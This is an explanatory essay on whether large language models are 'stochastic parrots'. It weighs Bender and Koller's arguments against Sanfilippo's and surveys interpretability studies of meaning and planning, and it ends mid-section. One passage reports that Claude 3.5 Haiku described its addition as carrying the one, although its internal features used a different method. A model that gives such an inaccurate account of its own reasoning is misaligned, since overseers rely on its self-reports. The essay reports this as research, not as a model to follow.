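# Salvatore Sanfilippo's argument against the "stochastic parrot" view of language models

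## What the "stochastic parrot" description says

A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, without access to their meaning. The linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 to describe large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The phrase has since become shorthand for the looser view that these models only repeat what they have read.

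Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, has disputed the "stochastic parrot" description since January 2024. He argues that LLMs build internal representations of meaning and do more than recombine text. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the description denies, and its critics and admirers often disagree about that.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text and computes new lists. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Out of the last layer comes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

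pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and the vocabulary holds only "stove", "table" and "moon", with logits of 4, 3 and 0. The probabilities are then about 72%, 27% and 1%. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. The random draw, called sampling, is the stochastic part. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains "stochastic" with the example of a poker hand, where nobody can predict which two cards a player will get, but over many deals the frequencies settle into a known distribution.

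The logits come from training. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal settings so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the kettle example, it is 0.33 if the next word was "stove" and 4.33 if it was "moon". This procedure doesn't specify what the activations should contain. Training can favor any pattern that lowers the penalty, and most of the disagreement is about what sort of patterns those are.

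The "stochastic parrot" description is easier to defend for n-gram models, an older kind of language model that is a table of which words follow which. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that these models predict each word from a short run of preceding words, usually five or fewer, and mention an English one with 1.8 trillion entries. They accept that the Transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, takes in much longer stretches of text and produces text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. They still group the two together because both learn by predicting strings.

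### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made the argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" a year before the phrase appeared. The paper separates form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. The paper defines it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is outside language. Every intent must concern something outside language, though that thing may be abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary.

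They then imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well and can even compose new sentences like those B used to send, since such exchanges need little more than internal coherence. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for comments. O has never seen a rope or a coconut and could not pick either out of a row of objects. It has noticed that B tended to reply to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes a person wrote the reply and supplies the meaning herself.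 Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that O would not know how to answer.

This argument is better than its reputation among programmers suggests. It depends on what the data leave out, not on a stupid learner or a shortage of text, since O is brilliant and may listen for as long as it likes. In a second, simpler thought experiment, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller say themselves that the test is unfair, and this supports their argument, because the training data never contained the information needed to pass it. They also cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's observation that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Children don't seem to learn from form alone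 either. For example, Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it.

The story makes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has held up poorly. In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do far better. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a hostile but careful reply, Gyges points out that some LLMs trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. Gyges also cites a 2023 test in which an early GPT-4, reportedly a text-only version, explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer put the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, the laptop on the eggs, and the bottle and nail on top.

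That matters because Bender and Koller considered the objection that, with enough text, O might keep giving good replies without learning meaning. They answered that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. Evidently it would not have to, so either a system can learn something like meaning from text or it can answer new questions well without meaning. Bender's later position amounts to the second option. On her definition, O has not learned meaning because it still cannot point to a coconut, even if it gives good advice about catapults.

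### The 2021 passage

Most of the paper by Bender and colleagues is about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text scraped from the web, and datasets too large for anyone to document. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a section on why people take a model's output for meaningful text. Bender and colleagues argue that people interpret language by imagining whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs, purposes and shared knowledge with them, and that they do this even when no person wrote the text. One example is a fluent biography of a Russian mercenary leader that GPT-3 produced in answer to a one-line question.

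"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then argues that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and that it does not rest on "any model of the world" or on a picture of what the reader is thinking. The paper bases this on the training data, in which it finds no sharing of thoughts with a listener, and on the machine's inability to share any. It therefore defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning".

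"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives a real example of the practical danger. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation read smoothly, and people took that as a sign that someone had meant it. The paper also proposes a test for telling real communicative intent from a system that only steers its output towards a topic or style. The test is whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

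The sentence about training data looks like the weakest in the passage, since the web consists largely of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading, answers this objection by arguing that the data preserve the words of these exchanges but not the intent behind them. Salvaggio compares this to a dog, which can go to church without being Catholic. Live data would not change this, Salvaggio argues, because a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left gets the answer as more text and responds to it as it would to any other prompt. Salvaggio is less comfortable with the claim that the text involves no model of the reader, because companies now tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which shapes the text around an imagined reader. This reservation seems right, and it is a sizeable concession from someone sympathetic to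 the paper.

The denial of "any model of the world" matters most. Salvaggio reads it mildly, as saying that a model may have a picture of how people talk, which differs from the state of the world. The phrase can also be read more strongly, as saying that nothing inside the network both represents things or places and guides what it writes. Researchers can look for such representations.

### Bender's clarifications of 2026

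In a May 2026 Medium post, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", Bender calls "stochastic parrot" a description rather than an empirical hypothesis. She says a model's output is usually a "remix" of its training text rather than a copy. She grants that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a very thin way.

An interview with Gwendolyn Rak in IEEE Spectrum followed on 30 June, according to Bender's *Media* page. AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, reports that Bender said the phrase only ever referred to LLMs that generate synthetic text, not to all AI, and that she did not intend it as an insult. The narrow scope fits her other writing. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies and classifies LLMs as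 machines for generating synthetic media.

The phrase can be wrong even if it was offered as a description rather than a hypothesis. If the stitching is not haphazard, or if a network uses a model of some part of the world while generating text, then that part of the description is inaccurate. Bender's case is strongest on the definition of meaning, which no experiment on activations can overturn by itself.

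### Three claims under one name

People who argue about stochastic parrots tend to run together three claims:

- **(a)** LLMs only track which words follow which.
- **(b)** LLMs can only recombine their training text.
- **(c)** LLMs lack meaning because they learn from form alone.

Bender holds (c). It is the thesis of the 2020 paper, and the 2021 passage rests on it.

It is harder to attribute (a) to her. Read narrowly, (a) is true of n-gram tables, but Bender and Koller already knew that neural models go further. They cite findings that such models pick up grammatical structure, word classes and similarity of meaning, which they call a weak reflection of the real thing. She would presumably accept (a) if "which words follow which" covers every regularity in text, however abstract. Bender (2024) uses this broad reading in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, where she introduces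 a language model as a model of a distribution. But (a) then rules out very little, since a network might need a rather detailed picture of kitchens to get the distribution of sentences about kettles right.

By using the word "remix", she commits herself to a weak form of (b). The model's material comes from its training text, but the result need not match anything in that text. How far the result can differ from that text is a separate question. The bear episode implied that it could not differ much, and later models have made that part of the argument outdated.

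Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. A network might contain an elaborate representation of coconuts and write new things about them, yet have no link to an actual coconut. In that case (a) and (b) would be false, but (c) would still be true. Claim (c) also doesn't support the view that LLMs cannot program or do mathematics. Gyges complains, with some justification, that people use the phrase as a general-purpose dismissal of what the models can do.

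Two objections do apply to (c). The first is that it follows trivially from its definitions, since meaning is said to require something outside language and the training data are language. The second, which Gyges adds, is that rival theories locate meaning at least partly in patterns of use or in an expression's role in inference, and that people learn group theory and habeas corpus mostly through words. The first objection goes a little too far. Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of people's intents into form, and their definition leaves open the substantive question of whether a learner can recover those intents from the text. They argue that text holds too little signal for this. The objection about rival theories is better, and no experiment will decide between those theories.

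The other objection is that the premise is out of date. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allowed that meaning might be learnable from text paired with "grounding data of some kind". They conceded that unit tests in Java code, which state what a program should return for a given input, would give a suitably equipped learner partial grounding. Gyges points out that current models train on images paired with text and on whether the code they write runs and passes its tests. By Bender and Koller's 2020 criterion, that is some grounding, and Bender's "very thin" concession on images grants part of it. So (c) holds in full only for a model that has learned only from text, and the leading models of 2026 have not.

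## Sanfilippo's case that LLMs learn more than word statistics

Sanfilippo argues mainly against claim (a), that LLMs only track which words follow which. He made one argument on his blog in January 2024 and two more in April 2025, in a Hacker News thread about the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Other programmers in the thread objected to nearly everything he wrote. They were right about much of it, though mostly not about his conclusion.

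### The abstract model

Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez, based his argument on his heavy use of LLMs for programming during 2023. He thought the models blended their training data in ways that random regurgitation could not produce. He argued that predicting the next token forces an LLM to build "some form of abstract model". He called this model "weak, patchy, and imperfect", but said it must exist, given what people observe.

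Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation: one compares the hypotheses that might account for an observation and accepts the one that explains it best. The method is respectable, but its conclusions depend on which hypotheses are compared, and Sanfilippo considers only two rivals to his own. One is random regurgitation. The other is that the words merely give an impression of meaning, which he thinks nobody who has worked enough with LLMs can believe. He doesn't consider a network that contains a huge number of narrow rules of thumb, each good for one kind of text, and nothing more general. Such a network might also write useful programs. Sanfilippo comes close to conceding this when he uses the word "patchy", since it's hard to say at what point a collection of rules becomes a patchy model. The inference also leaves open whether the abstract model is a model of programs,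 of the world, or only of how people write.

"Forces" needs some defence too, because a network can also lower its training penalty by memorising. Training forces a network to learn something more only where memorising cannot work. Parley (2026) built such a case in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, using an invented grammar in which hidden symbols branch into further hidden symbols, over three levels, until only visible tokens remain. Small networks had to predict the last token of each sentence without ever seeing the hidden symbols. A single sentence shape allows about 10¹⁶ sentences, far more than any training set could hold. The best possible predictor works out which hidden symbols could have produced the sentence and computes the probabilities from those. The networks' error fell in distinct steps, and at each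 step Parley could read a further level of hidden symbols from their activations.

So next-token training can produce a representation of something that never appears explicitly in the text, as Sanfilippo inferred. However, the hidden symbols in this experiment are part of grammar, which Bender and Koller count as form. The result is evidence against a narrow reading of (a) but does not affect (c).

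### Summaries

Sanfilippo's second argument is that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could summarise a text well enough. He sees "no probabilistic link" between a text's words and its gist, so he concludes that a model that can summarise must do something other than predict words by probability.

This is false if taken literally. Two things have a probabilistic link if knowing one changes the odds of the other, and a summary that mentions glaciers is far more likely to belong to an article about glaciers than to one about tax law. Several people in the thread made this point. One said that ordinary statistical methods would find very strong correlations between texts and their summaries, given many examples. Another sketched a summariser with no neural network, which would predict from the long text which pairs and triples of words the summary should contain, then string them together using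 an n-gram model of summaries.

That machine would probably get the topic right. It would have more trouble with a several-paragraph article about a city's suit against a bank, since "the city sued the bank" and "the bank sued the city" contain the same words. Sanfilippo was answering the view that an LLM is a better Markov chain, a system that picks each word based on the last few. He has a point against that view, because a five-word n-gram model given an article followed by "Summary:" predicts the next word from at most the last four words, which don't contain the gist.

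A third commenter argued that fine-tuning, the further training that turns an LLM into a chatbot, had shown the models what a summary looks like but not what it means. This doesn't fit Sanfilippo's example very well, because the original GPT-3 had no such tuning.

The trouble with the argument is the word "probabilistic". Any system that produces text in response to other text defines a conditional probability for every possible output. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write it for a prompt x and an output of n tokens as a product, one factor per token:

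P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The formula P(y | x) describes a journalist as well as it describes an LLM. If one could ask her to summarise the same article a thousand times, wiping her memory after each attempt, the frequencies of her summaries would estimate P(y | x). Nobody would conclude from this that she hadn't understood the article. As the commenter klipt wrote in the thread with Sanfilippo, "You can model the whole universe with probabilities!" Calling an LLM's output probabilistic is therefore uninformative, and Sanfilippo is wrong to deny that it is probabilistic.

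The way the system computes the probabilities matters. A program could answer "47 + 38 =" by looking the sum up in a table or by carrying the one, and either way it would give "85" a probability of 100%. Grzankowski (2024) argues similarly in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that describing a model only in terms of next-token prediction leaves out how it arrives at an output. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. The analogy works as a reply to people who think the training task settles whether LLMs understand anything. It isn't evidence that they do, because training on the same task could also have produced a table.

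### One correct token

Sanfilippo's third argument starts from the training data, where the target at each position is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. He concludes that LLMs "don't learn probabilities, they learn how to continue the sentence". He says developers apply softmax for mathematical reasons, and he interprets the logits as measuring how much sense it would make to say each word next.

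Klipt replied with two sentences, "For breakfast I had oats" and "For breakfast I had eggs". Suppose both are equally common in the training text, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "oats", with the rest going to "eggs". The average penalty is then

L(q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

If the model gives each word 50%, the penalty is 0.693 every time. If it gives "oats" 90% and "eggs" 10%, the penalty is 0.105 on the first sentence but 2.303 on the second, and the average rises to 1.204. No split gives a lower average than 50/50. In general, the average penalty cannot fall below the conditional entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Parley also uses this rule. A model reaches that minimum only if its probabilities match the true ones.

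Each training sentence pushes the logit for "oats" by an amount proportional to the target minus the current probability. When the probability of "oats" is 90%, an "oats" sentence pushes the logit up by 0.1 and an "eggs" sentence pushes it down by 0.9. The logit falls until the two pushes cancel at 50%. No single sentence contains this probability, but the model learns it because training adds up the pushes from many sentences.

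Looking at the logits before the softmax doesn't help either, because they carry the same information as the probabilities. Each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. When Sanfilippo described logits as a preference for one word "more than the others" and for another "a bit less", a commenter called cplat correctly replied that this sounded very much like a probability distribution.

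Sanfilippo doesn't quite make a better argument, which is that the probabilities a model learns for long texts cannot be mere counts. His breakfast example works because the same four words recur, but almost any passage of a few hundred words occurs only once in the training text, so there is no frequency for the model to copy. It has to treat the passage as similar to others, and the training target doesn't specify whether the similarities that count are shared phrases, topics or situations.

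When cplat pressed him, Sanfilippo moved in this direction. If one insists on probability, antirez wrote, one should think of the probability of correctly expressing the sentence or idea that the activations represent, which he distinguished from how such a sentence continues in general. With z for the possible ideas, the restatement looks like this:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(z | text) × P(next token | z, text), summed over every z

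The left side is the objectors' probability and the right side is one way of computing it, so both can describe the same network. For instance, if the speaker said earlier that she is vegan, a network might represent that fact and then assign "eggs" a very low probability. Parley's ideal predictor has this form, with the hidden grammar symbols as z.

Cplat asked for a citation, pointing out that older statistical models also compress their data into internal coordinates, and that these coordinates don't necessarily represent ideas. The request was fair, because the restated claim needs evidence from inside a network. Sanfilippo had mentioned such evidence, saying that the activations already hold much of the sentence to come, but he gave no source.

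### Training after the text

Sanfilippo's distinction between what a model says and how text generally continues is better supported by the later stages of training than by the first. In those later stages, developers train LLMs on people's ratings of their answers or on whether the answers are correct. This makes tokens more probable if they lead to rewarded answers, however rare they are in ordinary text. If raters always preferred oats, the model would become more likely to say "oats" even though the training text is evenly divided.

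Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured an effect of this kind. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further on human preferences. Both had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in one-shot games, the models with preference training won about four times as often as they lost. Shapira and colleagues suggest that preference training shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of, which works well enough for predicting simple choices but misses the retaliation and grudges of a long game.

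So a chatbot's probabilities are no longer estimates of what people would write or do next. This supports Sanfilippo's conclusion but not his explanation, because the change comes from a different reward and would happen whether or not the network represents ideas.

The same goes for his further evidence that the logits often strongly favour just two or three tokens, even where a sentence could continue in many more ways. He said that this was no accident. Yang and colleagues provide a way to check with their "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which gives the effective number of choices at each step. For the breakfast sentence, it is 2 when the model gives each of the two words 50%, and about 1.4 when it gives them 90% and 10%. In tests on Meta's Llama models, later training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an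 answer, the drop was as large as from 12 to 1.2.

Sanfilippo's observation is therefore accurate for chatbots, and if anything too cautious. But much of the narrowing comes from later training, which Yang and colleagues think works largely by steering the model towards stock openings such as "Sure". When they gave base models a short opening in the chatbot style, their output narrowed too. So a strong signal in a few tokens can reflect a habit of style as easily as a definite idea.

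### Frequencies first, meaning later

Sanfilippo also claimed that early in training, LLMs learn the probabilities of the next tokens, because that is the simplest function that reduces the error. Later, he wrote, the function "is no longer related to probabilities, but to the meaning of the sentence".

The first half has good support. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated fake text by drawing each token according to either its overall frequency or how often it follows the token before it. They then tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training, on this text. The models quickly got better at predicting it, reached a first peak between about 64 and 256 training steps, and then got worse until about step 1,000. This is consistent with learning simple frequencies first and then patterns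 that real text has and the fake text lacks. Later the larger models improved again and passed their early peak, apparently because they had learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics from its earlier tokens. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features had eclipsed the early ones, but the experiment doesn't identify those features or show that they concern meaning.

Other work fits the order he describes more directly. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models grasp the meaning that a grammatical pattern carries. In its tests, the OLMo2 models learned early which sentences are grammatical and only later what such patterns mean. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) traces features inside Pythia models that start as detectors of particular tokens and become more abstract, such as detectors of nouns made from verbs.

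But something like meaning also appears very early, sometimes before the detailed statistics of individual words. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied 450 copies of a small GPT-2 model saved during training. They compared verbs like "give" with verbs like "go". Both can precede "to the", but the noun that follows is a recipient for "give" and a place for "go". The model began to separate the two groups about 50 steps before it began to separate verbs within a group. For another two groups, both changes came at the same time. A comparison model built from word counts separated individual verbs before it separated the groups.

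Experiments with invented grammars have given conflicting results about what networks learn first. Parley's networks used pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens before they used the hidden structure, whereas Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that theirs learned the most abstract, global patterns first and overgeneralised from them. A plausible explanation for both results is that networks first learn whatever regularity is strongest in the data. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a small network separated animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions, because the broad distinction accounts for more of the pattern in the text. This explanation is consistent with Sanfilippo's reasoning about error reduction but not with the simple order of learning he describes,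 since learning a broad difference in meaning can be one of the easiest ways to reduce the error.

The second half of his claim is too strong. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested more than 1,400 saved copies of models. They tried to use three simple measures to predict the probability each model gave a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar it is to its context. These measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation at their peak early in training, depending on the model. They still explained at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models.

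Some of this proves little, because a reader who understood every word would also give high probabilities to common phrases. But the models also give common words higher probabilities than the preceding words justify, and understanding doesn't explain that. Traces of the early statistics also remain inside the networks. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that small parts of a network still compute which token tends to follow which, long after the whole network has stopped predicting that way. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds a record of overall word frequencies in the fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models.

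Sanfilippo's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that LLMs add to these statistics rather than abandon them. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the share of the variation that the three measures explained fell more for the largest Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters) than for the smaller ones. In the same phase of training, the largest models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

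## What experiments show about meaning and planning inside LLMs

In December 2025 Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, said defenders of the stochastic parrot view had made two claims, that LLMs have no representation of what a prompt means and that they have no representation of what they are about to say. He wrote that almost everybody had stopped saying this by 2025, but Bender's 2026 posts show that she had not. Sanfilippo mentioned "scientific hints" but cited no study, although cplat had asked him for a citation in April and still had not received one.

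The first denial is close to the 2021 paper's phrase "without any reference to meaning", though Bender is referring to a link to something outside language and Sanfilippo to a pattern inside the network. The second is mostly Sanfilippo's own reading, since the closest wording in the 2021 definition is "haphazardly". Still, both concern a network's activations, which researchers can examine.

### Reading a representation and changing it

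A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a property off another network's activations. Suppose h is the list of numbers at one layer and one token of a poem, and the question is whether h encodes the word that will end the next line. One collects h from many poems, along with the word that did end the line, and fits W and b in

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p gives a probability for every candidate word. If the probe also does well on new poems, then h contains the information in a form that is easy to read. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes of this kind on poems, but they warn that a probe can find information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read off its output many steps ahead, but nobody would say that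 counting by twos takes planning.

Changing the activations and letting the network continue gives stronger evidence. If replacing the pattern for one thing with the pattern for another changes the output as expected, the network was using the original pattern.

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a transformer on games of Othello written as lists of moves, and probes could then read the position of the pieces from its activations, although the network had never seen a board. As Ma and Rui recount, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing this internal board affected what the network did. The network therefore represents and uses something the text never states. Unlike prompts in English, though, Othello transcripts describe a small world of 64 squares and determine its state completely.

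### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same logic to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to approximate Haiku using 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and a person can often say what those inputs have in common, such as a reference to Texas. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then suppressed or boosted those features in Haiku itself.

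One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these, together with features for capitals, promoted "Austin". This suggests that Haiku wasn't just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, found using a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

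The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", and a table of which words follow which could not give a new answer to an unchanged prompt, let alone the right one for California. The result is slightly less clear-cut than it sounds, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin in addition to the two-step one.

Their experiment with languages is perhaps better evidence for Sanfilippo's first point. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. This took about six times the features' normal strength, which is a reason for some caution. According to Anthropic's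 plain-language summary, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. A pattern that plays the same role for "small", "petit" and "小" is not tied to any word form, and "representation of meaning" seems a natural name for it, unless one has already adopted Bender's definition.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They rightly call these cases existence proofs, since they show that such mechanisms exist but not how typical they are.

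One case in the same study should temper Sanfilippo's conclusion. Haiku adds by a method somewhere between looking up the sum and carrying the one. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they produce 95. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had carried the one. The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in quite different texts, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps to predict the year 1995. So the network does contain rules of thumb, as a critic of Sanfilippo might have guessed, but it reuses them far from ordinary sums, which fits his word "patchy" rather well.

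### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The main evidence on the second denial comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and find a rhyme only on reaching the end.

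Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" and change the earlier words to fit, so the hunger became "a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". The intervention changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, a verse about a bot named Claude included the line "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure measures how well the researchers could control the last word, and is only weak evidence of how often Haiku plans by itself. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed the features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan.

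In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic's newer work does little to answer this objection. In 2026 the company introduced a method that translates activations into sentences. On a simple couplet, those sentences described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end on "rabbit". This extends the finding to a much stronger model, but reading a plan from activations is weaker evidence than changing the plan and seeing a different line.

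### Planning in other models

Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, and their results conflict, though they mostly agree on what to look for. In forward planning, a representation of a later word helps cause the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. For example, a poet who chooses "rabbit" and then needs a reason to mention one is doing both.

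Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and computed

s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

Maar and colleagues added the vector s to the activations at a single token and let the model continue. After a line about a bird's wing, Google's Gemma 2 9B had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with s added it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes normally do. The researchers conclude that planning is universal, even in the smallest models.

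That claim is too strong. In most of these models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. If the activations for "wing" are altered so that the model treats it as a word like "night", the model will rhyme with "night" whether or not it planned ahead. The other test is better evidence of planning. The researchers gave the model finished second lines without the first line or the last word, and asked it to fill in the missing word. It restored the rhyme more often than chance, including when the researchers had steered the line towards that rhyme, so the middle of the line did lead towards its ending.

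However, Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and found little backward planning. Steering changed the rhyme with about 40% accuracy in the larger models, but the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The larger models mostly seemed to start the second line without a plan and to get the right sound from the first line when they neared the end. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the effect may be weak enough that whether it appears depends on the test.

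Ma and Rui came closest to repeating the Haiku experiment. In the larger models of three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though with only five pairs of poems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The swap had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because those models still drew on the rhyme word itself. The probe results alone would have suggested that they too planned the rhyme at the line break.

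Planning also appears outside poetry. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that promoted "an", and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Smaller models had fewer such features and often wrote "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks, which are closer to Sanfilippo's own use of LLMs. To compute the nth tetrahedral number, the model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in that formula was active well before the model wrote that digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model instead wrote a recursive function that gave wrong answers. It improvised on other tasks, and even on neighbouring tokens of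 the same task. It also improvised the ending of the carrot couplet, "a crunchy habit", where the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word.

These plans rarely extend far ahead. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better at predicting the eighth token ahead than a guess based on word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar limit for models writing out their reasoning. The correct token was among a probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, but accuracy fell after that. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also finds that the signal drops sharply with distance, though it grows stronger as a model's own output accumulates in the context.

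In April 2025 Sanfilippo said that the activations already hold much of the sentence to come. If he meant the exact words, these results count against his claim for ordinary prose. He might have meant the gist, which a probe for exact words could miss. Hanna and Ameisen mention earlier work that tried to decode a paragraph's topic before the model wrote it, but that work only read the activations and did not change them.

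Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might be scarce. During training on text, the network always receives the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue from an "a" that it chose badly. Training that rewards a model for its own finished answers should encourage more planning. They also found that larger models plan more. The leading models of 2026 are larger than any in these studies and have had much more of this reward-based training, so they probably plan more than Qwen-3 14B does, but apart from Anthropic's couplet experiment, this is a guess.

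### Orbits without gravity

The best evidence against Sanfilippo's picture comes from a study of planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then asked whether it had learned the law that produced the orbits, Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

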